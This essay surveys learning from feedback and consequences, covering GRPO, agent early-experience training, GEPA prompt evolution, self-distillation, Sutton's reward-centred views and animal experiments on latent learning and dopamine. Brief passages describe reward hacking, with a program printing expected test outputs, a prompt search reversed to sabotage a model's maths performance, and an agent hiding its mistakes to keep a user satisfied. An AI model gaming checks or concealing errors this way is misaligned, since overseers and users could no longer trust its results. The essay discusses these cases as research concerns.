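Language models usually learn from the results of their actions through reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running software tests or comparing an answer with the known answer to a mathematical problem. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, credited this training with large improvements in reasoning, citing the developers' own reports on OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi and Olmo.

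In a widely used algorithm called *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, the model answers the same question several times. A program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The answer's *advantage* is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward of the group.

Training then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. This is a policy-gradient method that compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question.

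Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem and two of them pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25, so the two successful programs have an advantage of 0.75 and the other six have −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them, even if the error messages were informative.

Even when some answers pass, the reward provides very little information about each one. If a quarter of attempts pass, each result carries about 0.8 bits of information. Hübotter and colleagues printed a 5,549-token answer that a GRPO-trained model gave to a multiple-choice chemistry question. The answer repeats one calculation four times, includes a remark that it is going in circles, and ends with the wrong choice. GRPO would give every token in such an answer the same negative advantage, including those in any sensible steps.

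### Trying what the expert didn't do

Many tasks have no automatic check. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online form that seems to go through, although the website never indicates whether each entry was correct. Developers usually train agents for such tasks to imitate expert demonstrations. These show only what the expert did, so the agent doesn't learn what happens after a mistake.

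Zhang and colleagues let the model make mistakes. At each state s in the demonstrations, the model proposes several alternatives to the expert's action a*, tries each one and records the next state s′. This can produce ten times as many examples as the demonstrations contain, but it requires an environment that can return to the same state for each alternative, which live websites often can't do.

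Their first method, *implicit world modelling*, trains the model to predict the next state by minimising

− Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

over the expert's actions and the model's own. An agent that enters an invalid date on a flight-booking site, for example, learns to predict the error message. Afterwards, the same network learns to imitate the expert's actions. No planner searches through the predictions, as in V-JEPA 2. They can affect the agent's choices only because the same weights produce both.

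Their second method, *self-reflection*, gives the model the expert's action, an alternative and the result of each, and asks it to explain why the expert's action was better. Training then teaches the model to produce this explanation c, followed by the expert's action, when it is given only the state:

− Σ log p(c, a* | s).

In one online-shopping task, the customer has a budget of $20. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15, but the model proposes a red one for $30. The explanation is that the red shirt is too expensive, and this lesson also applies to other products, such as shoes.

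Zhang and colleagues tested both methods with three language models in eight environments. The results for the largest of the three, which has 8 billion parameters, were:

| Environment | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science procedures (ScienceWorld) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
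| Using software tools (BFCLv3) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tools from several domains (Tau-Bench) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Answering questions by searching (SearchQA) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Using websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The figures are success rates in per cent, except for SearchQA, where they measure how closely the answer matches the correct one. Both methods beat imitation with every model in every environment, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. World modelling helped most in the online shop, where pages respond predictably to clicks, while self-reflection was better for plans with many constraints. Agents trained with either method also did better in unfamiliar situations. In a version of the household tasks that differed from the demonstrations, imitation scored 63.3%, self-reflection 72.7% and world modelling 78.1%.

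Much of this improvement seems to come from the consequences. Zhang and colleagues also asked the model to explain the expert's actions without trying any alternatives. Training on those explanations reduced success in the online shop from 47.3% to 25.0%. The model had no evidence for its explanations and may have invented some of the facts in them. They also trained the model to prefer the expert's action to its own alternatives, but left out what each had led to. This raised success to 53.1%, less than either of their methods achieved, and the training soon became unstable.

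### The expert as the evaluation

This training uses no reward, so it is a good example of learning from consequences without one. But the expert still supplies an evaluation. In self-reflection, the model has to explain why the expert's action was better, without judging whether it was. If the expert had bought the red shirt by mistake, the model would have had to defend that choice. In world modelling, learning to predict an error message doesn't teach the agent to avoid the error. It learns that in the second stage, by imitating an expert who avoided it.

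In one experiment, self-reflection worked best with two to four alternative actions per state, and adding more brought little further improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggested that longer lists sometimes included other actions that would also have succeeded. The method treats these as inferior to the expert's action because its only measure of success is comparison with the expert.

The method gets more out of each demonstration than imitation does. In the online shop, agents trained on an eighth of the demonstrations did better than imitators trained on all of them. For the household tasks, half were enough. This is useful because expert demonstrations are expensive, but the method still needs some, since an agent without any would have nothing to compare its actions with.

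Zhang and colleagues also added reinforcement learning in the three environments where a reward was available. They ran GRPO for the same number of steps from each starting point. Agents that had first learned from their own actions always performed better after GRPO than those that had only imitated demonstrations. Their lead grew in the household tasks and shrank in some other cases. GRPO without any earlier training on demonstrations did worst and was unstable.

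These results support combining the two kinds of learning more than replacing one with the other. Zhang and colleagues called their approach a bridge to reinforcement learning. The world model and the explanations give the agent a better starting policy, and training on the reward can then make it better than the expert, which imitation alone isn't designed to do.

### Notes and rewritten prompts

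A language model can also learn from written lessons in its prompt, without any change to its weights. After a failed attempt, the program has the model write down what went wrong and adds the answer to the prompt for its next attempt. Researchers developed several versions of this *reflection* method from 2023 onwards. Its main weakness is that the model may not detect that it failed. Zhang and colleagues cited later studies in which reflection often didn't work without outside feedback, such as a reward. The island agents had the advantage of a simulator that showed them where each cube landed.

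Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, turned reflection into a systematic search for better prompts. Their algorithm keeps a pool of candidate prompts, which at first contains only a simple one, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool and run it on a few training tasks.
2. Collect the model's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors or a list of unmet requirements.
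3. Ask a language model to work out from this record what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same tasks, and discard it if its average score hasn't improved.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on a separate set of tasks.

When the algorithm has used up its allowance of attempts, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the separate set.

In the first step, the algorithm favours prompts that have the top score on many individual tasks, even if another prompt has a higher average. A prompt that solves one unusual problem can therefore be kept long enough to contribute to a better one. On four groups of tasks, this rule achieved an average score of 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always rewriting the prompt with the highest average.

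The rewritten prompts contain fairly specific advice. One system had to answer questions by searching for documents twice. Its first prompt was only an instruction to produce a search query. After several rounds, the prompt included advice to search for whatever the first document had left out, rather than rephrase the original question. For example, if that document gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the system should look up the region.

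Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on a model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO had 24,000 attempts for each group of tasks.

| Tasks | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
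| Delegating work without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better on five of the six, though by less than a point on one. GRPO did clearly better at competition mathematics. One plausible reason is that a paragraph of advice can explain how to search for documents, but can't make a model much better at algebra. GRPO changes the weights, so it can improve skills that are hard to put into words. Agrawal and colleagues used a form of GRPO that trains a small number of added weights, but they got a similar result when they trained all of the model's weights.

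GEPA needed impressively few attempts on training tasks, between 79 and 737, to find its best prompts, but it spent most of its attempts scoring candidates on a separate set. Agrawal and colleagues wrote that these scores served only to select candidates and provided no learning signal. The difference between selection and learning is slight here, because a prompt that scores badly never gets the chance to influence later ones. GEPA uses written feedback to propose changes and scores to decide which ones to keep, so it still maximises a scalar even though it doesn't use policy gradients.

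In a further experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed that scalar, so that the algorithm looked for prompts that made a model *worse* at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. It found a prompt that mixed the instructions with trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's success rate fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with a placeholder where the number should have been. The algorithm still learned from written feedback in the same way, but reversing the evaluation reversed what counted as an improvement, as with the swapped charger and hot plate.

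### The same model as student and teacher

Notes in a prompt take up space and help the model only while they remain there. Hübotter and colleagues found a way to train the lessons into the weights instead. Their method builds on *distillation*, in which one model learns to match the predictions of a stronger one. A developer training the best available model has no stronger one to use, so the method uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student gets only the question, while the teacher, which is either the same network or a slowly updated copy, also gets feedback on the student's attempt.

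The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's answer and recalculates the probability of each token in the light of the feedback. Each token then gets its own advantage:

A = ln( probability with the feedback / probability without it ).

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the student writes a correct one. The feedback is "Don't include n", which could easily be a user's reply. The teacher now gives a low probability to the "+ 1" that made the function include n, but its probabilities for most of the other tokens are close to the student's. If the student gave "+ 1" a probability of 80% and the teacher gives it 10%, its advantage is ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. A token with the same probability under both has an advantage of 0. Training therefore changes the "+ 1" and leaves most of the program alone, whereas GRPO would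 have penalised all of it equally.

Hübotter and colleagues tested this on 131 programming problems, using a model with 8 billion parameters that solved 27.9% of them before training. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and self-distillation to 48.8%. Self-distillation reached GRPO's final level with a quarter as many attempts. It still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the advantages over each answer, so that every token in the answer got the same value, as in GRPO. The improvement therefore came partly from the content of the feedback and partly from applying it to particular tokens.

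The method depends on the model's ability to analyse its own mistakes. It outperformed GRPO only slightly with the smallest model in the same family, and did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older family. Combining the two kinds of advantage helped the weakest model but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

Tests still contribute to the result, because they identify successful attempts. If the model has solved a problem in another attempt, the teacher's prompt includes that solution. Hübotter and colleagues compared the two sources of feedback after 60 training steps:

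| Feedback given to the teacher | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Output from the tests, such as error messages | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own successful solutions | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |

Test output alone produced most of the improvement, which is good evidence that a language model can learn a lot from a description of what its program did. But successful solutions helped slightly more, and the method needs a pass-or-fail result to identify them. In tasks that provided only a score, these solutions were the only feedback. Self-distillation still averaged about 70% on those tasks, compared with 67% for GRPO, although GRPO did better on biology questions.

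The clearest example of learning before any success came from very hard problems, which the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. GRPO can't start learning from such a problem until the model happens to solve it, whereas self-distillation could update the model after every failure. Repeated guessing needed three times as many attempts to have the same chance of finding a solution, and so did keeping the earlier failures in the prompt.

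Even then, the feedback included an evaluation as well as consequences. "Division by zero" describes what a program did, and a programmer testing an error handler might want to see it. The teacher's prompt describes the earlier attempt as unsuccessful and includes a request for a correct solution, which makes the crash something to avoid. The evaluation is now in words, and the model has to apply it to each token itself.

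Hübotter and colleagues still called their method reinforcement learning, and showed that it is a policy-gradient method with different advantages. They blamed the weakness of GRPO on reducing feedback to a single number rather than on reinforcement learning itself. They acknowledged that their updates don't exactly optimise expected reward. Self-distillation goes further than GEPA towards learning without a scalar, since it can train the model on written feedback alone. In the programming experiments, though, the feedback and the score came from the same tests.

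This also limits how far these methods can prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A program might recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs. Written feedback can help, because a reviewer can point out the trick. But GEPA would keep a prompt that encouraged the trick if it raised the score, and self-distillation would present the cheating program to the teacher as a correct solution. Early experience gives the agent no score to exploit, though the agent can still copy an expert's bad habits. Reward hacking also becomes possible again if developers add reinforcement learning afterwards.

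### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) made the best-known case for machines that learn from what their actions cause. They argued that developers were running out of human text that could still improve the best models, and that copying people can't produce discoveries that no person has made. They concluded that agents should learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years instead of in short conversations. Their example was AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work. It then generated another 100 million by reinforcement learning with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

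Silver and Sutton emphasised experience but kept reward. They objected to *human prejudgement*, in which a person rates an action before anyone knows its results, as when an expert approves a cake recipe by reading it. If someone instead bakes the cake, eats it and reports that it was delicious, that report is what Silver and Sutton called a *grounded* reward. An agent that learns from prejudgements can't discover a recipe that looks wrong to the expert but tastes good. Silver and Sutton's proposal still relies on evaluation, but it evaluates the consequences of actions instead of the actions themselves.

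They also defined reinforcement learning broadly, as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error, whether in the weights or in the text the model is reading. Under this definition, GEPA, self-distillation and the note-taking methods all count as reinforcement learning. Whether these methods replace it therefore depends partly on how the term is defined, and it is more useful to ask which of them still need a scalar.

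*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post in reply, agreed that machines need signals from what really happened, but objected that people also learn a great deal from each other through language. The results of GEPA and self-distillation give this objection some support, since a sentence of feedback often helped more than many scores.

Silver and Sutton recognised that an assistant can't always maximise the same fixed quantity. They proposed using a neural network as the reward function, which takes in the agent's interactions with its user and environment and outputs a number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user wants to get fitter, or be an exam result if the user wants to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction then corrects the reward function over time. This resembles the simulated evolution of Singh and colleagues, in which an outer process searches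 for a reward function and the agent learns from it, except that user satisfaction replaces evolutionary fitness.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agreed that powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagreed that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow instructions or care about people. Adjusting a reward function through feedback can work only if at least one of the available settings is good, and Byrnes thought that researchers still needed theoretical progress to find a family of reward functions that includes a good one. His argument was about agents that get nearly all their tendencies from reinforcement learning, unlike language models, which get most of theirs from human writing. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he also expected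 trouble because programmers write reward functions in code, which can't convey intentions as ordinary language can.

In the Spanish exam example, an agent could raise the user's result by drilling them on old papers, and the user might be satisfied until they tried to hold a conversation in Spanish. They could then complain, and the reward function could improve. This is probably good enough for a language tutor, because the mistake does little harm and is easy to notice. It is much less reassuring for an agent whose mistakes are irreversible, or one that has learned to keep its user satisfied by hiding them. Silver and Sutton explain how to revise a reward, but their proposal doesn't guarantee that the revision will come in time.

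### Sutton's new company

Sutton has since become more critical of language models, but not of reward. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026, he described an architecture called OaK ("options and knowledge"). According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he wanted an agent that starts with no built-in knowledge of its world and sets its own sub-problems in pursuit of reward. He showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, and suggested that the baby was setting itself problems such as how to make a sound happen again.

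*The Oak Architecture*, the NeurIPS abstract of an earlier talk by Sutton, lists five steps, illustrated here with the corridor. First, the agent constructs a feature of its experience, such as being in cell 4. Second, it sets itself the task of bringing this feature about. Third, it learns an *option*, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as going right until it reaches cell 4. Fourth, it learns a model of where the option leads and what reward it collects on the way. Fifth, it plans with whole options instead of single moves. The tasks resemble the goals that curious agents choose for themselves, but in OaK they serve an overall reward.

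In July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which will pursue this approach. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes the company's announcement as affirming its belief in reinforcement learning. In the same announcement, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. He wants to replace the way neural networks learn and the practice of training them once on a fixed dataset. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he described having a goal as a central part of the mind.

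Rich Sutton's main complaint about generative models is that they imitate well but can't evaluate their own output, and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The experiments with written feedback partly support him, since reflection often fails when a model has no feedback beyond its own assessment. But self-distillation suggests that a model can judge much of its own work, token by token, once it is given the results. This ability seems to depend more on access to consequences than on whether the system began as an imitator.

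According to The Decoder, Oak Lab eventually hopes to build a trillion-parameter agent that can keep learning and planning while it acts, using only 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Sutton does not yet have a large-scale example of OaK. In his lecture, he said this was mainly because there is no reliable method for continual learning. Networks that keep training tend to forget old skills or lose the ability to acquire new ones. He was more optimistic in the Sequoia interview, where he called the forgetting "totally curable". Hübotter and colleagues found only mild forgetting after training on programming tasks. The average score on unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 under self-distillation and to 41.8 under GRPO. But this was a single round of training on one kind of task, and an OaK agent would have to keep learning for as long as it ran.

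## What animal experiments say about learning without reward

Animals learn throughout their lives, as Sutton wants an OaK agent to do. Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether animals need rewards to learn. Experiments with rats in mazes provided the first evidence that they may not. Neuroscientists now study the question by measuring dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others.

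### Ten days without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that learning strengthened connections between what an animal senses and what it does. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), they often compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that links incoming signals to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman thought that rats also learned how the places in a maze were connected.

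In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik compared three groups of hungry rats that ran through a maze once a day. The first group always found food in the goal box, the second never did, and the third found food there only from day 11. For ten days, the third group made far more wrong turns than the first. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook graph of the data, shows that on day 12, after a single meal in the goal box, the third group did as well as the first. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without a reward but had no reason to use it until food appeared. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

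An agent that learned only from food, by temporal-difference learning, could not do this. Without food, every reward and every estimate is 0, so each correction is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. After ten days the agent has learned nothing. The meal on day 11 raises only the estimate for the last junction. As in the five-cell corridor, this value spreads back one step per run, so a maze with 14 junctions takes about two weeks.

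An agent with a world model does not have this difficulty, because it can learn where each turn leads during the first ten days, find the food on day 11 and plan a route on day 12. This agent is still a reward maximiser, so the sudden fall in errors is not evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) simulated the experiment with an agent that used successor features, which let it learn how often it should expect to visit each place even before there was any reward. The agent explored a copy of Tolman's maze for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 trials with a reward of 5 at the goal. Once the reward appeared, it reached the goal more quickly than an agent that had not explored. Latent learning is therefore good evidence that animals can learn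 the effects of their actions without a reward, but it leaves open whether they choose their actions by maximising reward.

### Was leaving the maze a reward?

The rats that were fed only later in the experiment may have been rewarded from the start, because experimenters took them out of the maze after they reached the goal box. A rat that disliked the maze might have found this rewarding. The reward could have been strong enough to teach it the route but too weak to make it hurry until food was added.

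Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that they often overstated what latent learning shows. Persistent errors included the claims that it proves unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, and that behaviourist theories could not explain it.

An experiment by Karn and Munn, which Menezes and colleagues describe, helps to test the objection. Some rats explored a maze for five days, and each run ended when they reached the place where food would later appear. Other rats explored for as long, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were, so removal could not teach them a route to the food. These rats still learned faster than rats that had never explored, which suggests that a wish to leave doesn't explain the whole effect.

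However, the rats whose runs ended at the future food site learned fastest. The reward of leaving might explain this extra advantage, but Menezes and colleagues suggest another cause. Their agent's expected visits depend on the routes it has taken, so it stores more about how to reach the goal if its runs end there. The simulated agents showed the same advantage without any reward for leaving. Part of it may have come from extra practice at staying in the goal, which the simulation gave to agents whose runs ended there to represent the time rats spend confined.

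Exploration can also mislead an animal. In a study by Sutherland and Linggard, rats had to find a platform hidden under water. Rats that had previously learned a different platform location at first took longer than rats new to the pool, but soon did better. They may have had to give up a wrong expectation while still benefiting from what they knew about the pool.

A rat could do all of this with just a record of where each turn leads, without a map in its head. Tolman made the stronger claim that rats could use such a map to take shortcuts they had never tried. He tested this in the 1940s with the "sunburst" maze, which blocked the familiar path to the food and let rats choose a new one. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that his result replicated poorly and found little evidence that rats take shortcuts.

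### Dopamine as a prediction error

The best-known biological evidence for reward-based learning comes from recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys. When a monkey received juice unexpectedly, these cells fired in a burst. After many trials in which a light or sound preceded the juice, the cells fired in response to this cue instead and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice did not follow the cue, they briefly fired less than usual.

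In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that this pattern matches the bracketed term in the temporal-difference update, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the juice is worth 1, and ignore discounting:

| Event | r + V(s′) − V(s) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives unexpectedly | 1 + 0 − 0 | +1 |
| Cue appears, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 | +1 |
| Juice arrives as expected | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
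| Expected juice doesn't arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

Neuroscientists call this quantity the *reward prediction error*. A perfectly predicted reward produces no error, so the animal learns nothing new from it. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) reviews evidence on how the signal could change behaviour. Dopamine cells send many of their connections to the *striatum*, a part of the brain that helps select actions. A burst of dopamine there strengthens connections that were active just before the reward, so the same situation has more influence on the animal's actions next time.

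The match is impressive because computer scientists had developed temporal-difference learning without these recordings. But *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) explains that, in this theory, an animal learns only how much reward to expect after a cue. If a cue for juice and a cue for food predicted the same amount of reward, an animal that had learned nothing else would treat them alike.

Dopamine seems to signal more than errors in predicting reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) used a procedure called *sensory preconditioning* with rats. In this procedure, an animal might first learn that a tone comes before a light, then that the light comes before food. If it then expects food after the tone, it must have linked the tone and the light when neither had any value. Dopamine release in two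 parts of the rats' striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward.

These recordings show a correlation, so they don't establish that dopamine caused the rats to learn about the neutral cues. Still, they weaken the inference that animals maximise reward because they have dopamine signals. An agent also needs prediction errors to build a world model, whether or not anything it predicts is good.

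### Looking back from a reward

A more radical view is that dopamine does not signal a reward prediction error at all. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a model, ANCCR, in which animals mainly learn backwards, by working out what came before a reward.

Suppose a bell rings 100 times a day, food follows 20 of the rings, and food never comes without a ring. The forward probability (that food follows a ring) is 20%, and the backward probability (that a ring came before food) is 100%. An animal that knows how often each event occurs can calculate the forward probability from the backward one, since 100% × 20/100 = 20%. It therefore needs to update its memory only when food arrives, instead of after every ring.

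In ANCCR, dopamine marks a likely cause of a reward instead of an error in predicting it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that the model's memory of earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are further apart. This makes sense if an animal that eats once an hour has to look further back for a cause than one that eats every minute.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found strong evidence that the spacing of rewards matters. They played a short tone to thirsty mice about a second before a drop of sugar water, and recorded when the mice began to lick in anticipation. Groups of mice differed in the time between trials:

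| Time between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

The total times (number of trials multiplied by the gap) are almost the same, so removing nine trials out of ten made almost no difference to how long the mice took to learn. Dopamine followed the same rule, with a response to the tone appearing after 3.6 trials in mice with ten-minute gaps and after 36 trials in mice with one-minute gaps. Burke and colleagues also found the rule with electric shocks, where tripling the gap cut the number of trials needed to a third.

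Temporal-difference learning doesn't predict this. The modeller chooses its learning rate, α, and with a fixed α, more trials in the same time produce more learning. A modeller could make α proportional to the interval between rewards, but the theory gives no reason to do so. The dopamine response to the sugar itself also grew early in training, although a simple prediction-error account predicts that it should be largest at the start, when the sugar is most surprising.

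Qian and colleagues have defended the prediction-error account. They taught animals that a cue leads to a reward, then added extra rewards, either without warning or after a different cue. If a tone comes before 40 rewards and the experimenter adds another 40 of either kind, the tone now precedes half of all rewards. A simple retrospective learner should therefore respond less to the tone, by the same amount in both cases. But the unannounced rewards weakened the response more than the cued ones did. A forward-looking account can explain this, because the tone raises expectation less in an animal that already expects rewards at any moment.

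*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends ANCCR by suggesting that animals treat different cues for the same reward as similar. If every reward follows some cue, the general link between cues and rewards survives and protects the memory of the tone. This is possible, but it adds an assumption to explain a result that contradicted the simple version of the model. An experiment that varied how easily animals confuse the two cues would be a better test.

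The dispute is about how animals learn from rewards. In ANCCR, an important event, such as receiving sugar or a shock, triggers a search for its cause, so the brain still has to mark some consequences as important. If Burke and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning researchers may have the wrong learning rule for animals, but animals would still need to evaluate consequences.

### Learning by repetition

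Animals also form habits that can outlast the reason for them. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many times may keep pressing it after experimenters have made the food unappealing. Reinforcement learning researchers often attribute this to an old value estimate that the rat hasn't yet corrected. In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a simpler explanation, in which habits contain no values and strengthen through repetition alone.

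In their model, each action a in situation s has a habit strength H(s, a). Whenever the animal takes the action, its strength moves towards 1,

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1 − H(s, a)),

while the strengths of the other actions move towards 0. If the strength of a left turn starts at 0.5 and α is 0.2, two left turns raise it to 0.6 and then to 0.68. It makes no difference whether the turns led to food, to nothing or to a shock. A separate system takes account of rewards, and the animal's behaviour depends on both.

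The bracketed term is an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly the situation predicted that action. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found what appears to be this signal in mice (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). The mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to the left or right port, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. A correct choice earned a reward.

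Dopamine in the front of the striatum's lower part responded to rewards, as the standard theory predicts. Dopamine in its rearmost part, the *tail*, instead rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the half of the brain where the researchers were measuring it. Several results suggested that this was more than a signal of movement:

- It shrank as the mice learned which way to go, even after Greenstreet and colleagues accounted for changes in speed and turning.
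- It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial.
- It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, so that the sound no longer predicted the movement.
- It didn't respond significantly when a reward was larger or smaller than expected.

The signal also affects learning. Mice without the dopamine cells that supply the tail learned more slowly and never did as well as normal mice. Stimulating dopamine release there to reinforce a choice made mice more likely to repeat it. Pairing the stimulation with outcomes instead had no significant effect.

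This is the best evidence here that a brain uses a teaching signal without any value in it. But the signal strengthens any repeated action, whether or not it is correct, so a mouse that happened to go the wrong way several times would start to form a habit of doing so. Greenstreet and colleagues found in simulations and experiments that action prediction errors alone could not support reward-guided learning. The mice needed reward prediction errors to find the correct choice, and repetition then made that choice more stable. The habit system resembles a program that imitates an expert, except that it imitates the animal's own past choices.

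### Any surprise will do

Repetition also can't explain why an animal first singles out an action that has an interesting effect. In 2006, Peter Redgrave and Kevin Gurney suggested that a dopamine signal makes the animal repeat whatever it was doing when something unexpected happened. Dopamine cells often respond to a sudden event before the animal has looked at it, so the signal can't depend on a careful judgement of whether the event is good.

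Suppose a rat brushes against a lever and a light comes on. The light triggers a burst of dopamine, which makes the rat more likely to repeat its recent movements, most of which had nothing to do with the light. As it repeats them in different combinations, it finds out which one matters. The light soon becomes predictable, the bursts fade, and the rat has learned how to turn on the light. Redgrave and Gurney called this *action discovery*. If they are right, even an unpleasant surprise could briefly reinforce the action that caused it, until the animal discovers that the outcome is unpleasant.

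*Finding minimal action sequences with a simple evaluation of actions* (2014) tests whether such a crude signal can produce efficient behaviour. The simulated agents had no penalty per step and no discounting, which are the usual reasons a reinforcement learner prefers short routes. They had up to 115 steps to reach a target on a grid of 144 squares. When they succeeded, every move on the route became more likely, with the largest increases for the most recent moves.

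The agents still found the shortest route and used it for a long time. With much more training, though, they started making unnecessary moves again, because the rule also reinforced any detour that ended at the target. The agents therefore needed something else to stop them learning. In animals, learning could stop because the dopamine response to an event fades as the event becomes predictable.

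Action discovery is close to what critics of reward mean by learning from consequences, because the light need not be useful to the animal. But the animal still treats unexpected events differently from expected ones, as an agent with an intrinsic reward for surprise does. The simulation also shows only that the proposed mechanism could work, not that animals use it.

### How much of behaviour does reward explain?

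Learning from reward might explain more than these experiments suggest. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) argues that it may be enough, together with inherited tendencies, to explain how most or all non-human animals come to behave optimally. The paper's model relies on *conditioned reinforcement*, in which a neutral event becomes rewarding because it predicts a reward. A dog that often hears a click before it gets food will learn tricks just to hear the click. In this way, value can spread backwards through a long sequence of actions, much as it does in temporal-difference learning.

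In one simulation, a simulated animal could take a reward of 1 immediately or wait for a reward of 5. It took the small reward at first, but sometimes waited by chance, and eventually learned to wait. The model produced self-control, which many researchers had thought too sophisticated for this kind of learning. Enquist and colleagues added that species may inherit different tendencies to wait, since waiting often helps a cheetah that has seen its prey but seldom helps a toad.

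Their argument shows that reward could produce a great deal of animal behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that reward did produce it. The model also has no way to learn the layout of a maze in which nothing has any value.

The speakers at the Berkeley debates thought that reward explains much less. At the final session, in January 2026, Vafaii asked all six how much of biological behaviour standard reinforcement learning can explain, and how far it can go in building artificial agents. Sensorimotor AI published their answers:

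| Speaker | Biological behaviour | Building agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Lowet | 10–20% | Raises performance from 50% to 90% where automatic checks exist |
| Eli Sennesh | 10% | 80%, on a broad definition |
| Fritz Sommer | 10% | More than 10% |
| Anne Collins | 10–20% | About 30% |
| Niels Leadholm | 20% | No figure |
| Tom Ringstrom | 20–30% | About 80% for robots, nearer 10% for general intelligence |

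The agreement in the middle column is striking because Lowet was there to defend reinforcement learning. He pointed out that the *basal ganglia*, the brain structures that include the striatum, take up only 1.5% of the human brain, and that maximising reward is a poor description of seeing, walking or reading. Leadholm thought that mammals rely mainly on building structured models of the world from what they sense and do. Ringstrom gave the highest figure, but put the chance at zero for explaining why someone moves to a new city to start a new career. Collins warned that engineers, psychologists and neuroscientists mean different things by "reinforcement learning", so the speakers may not all have been estimating the same thing.

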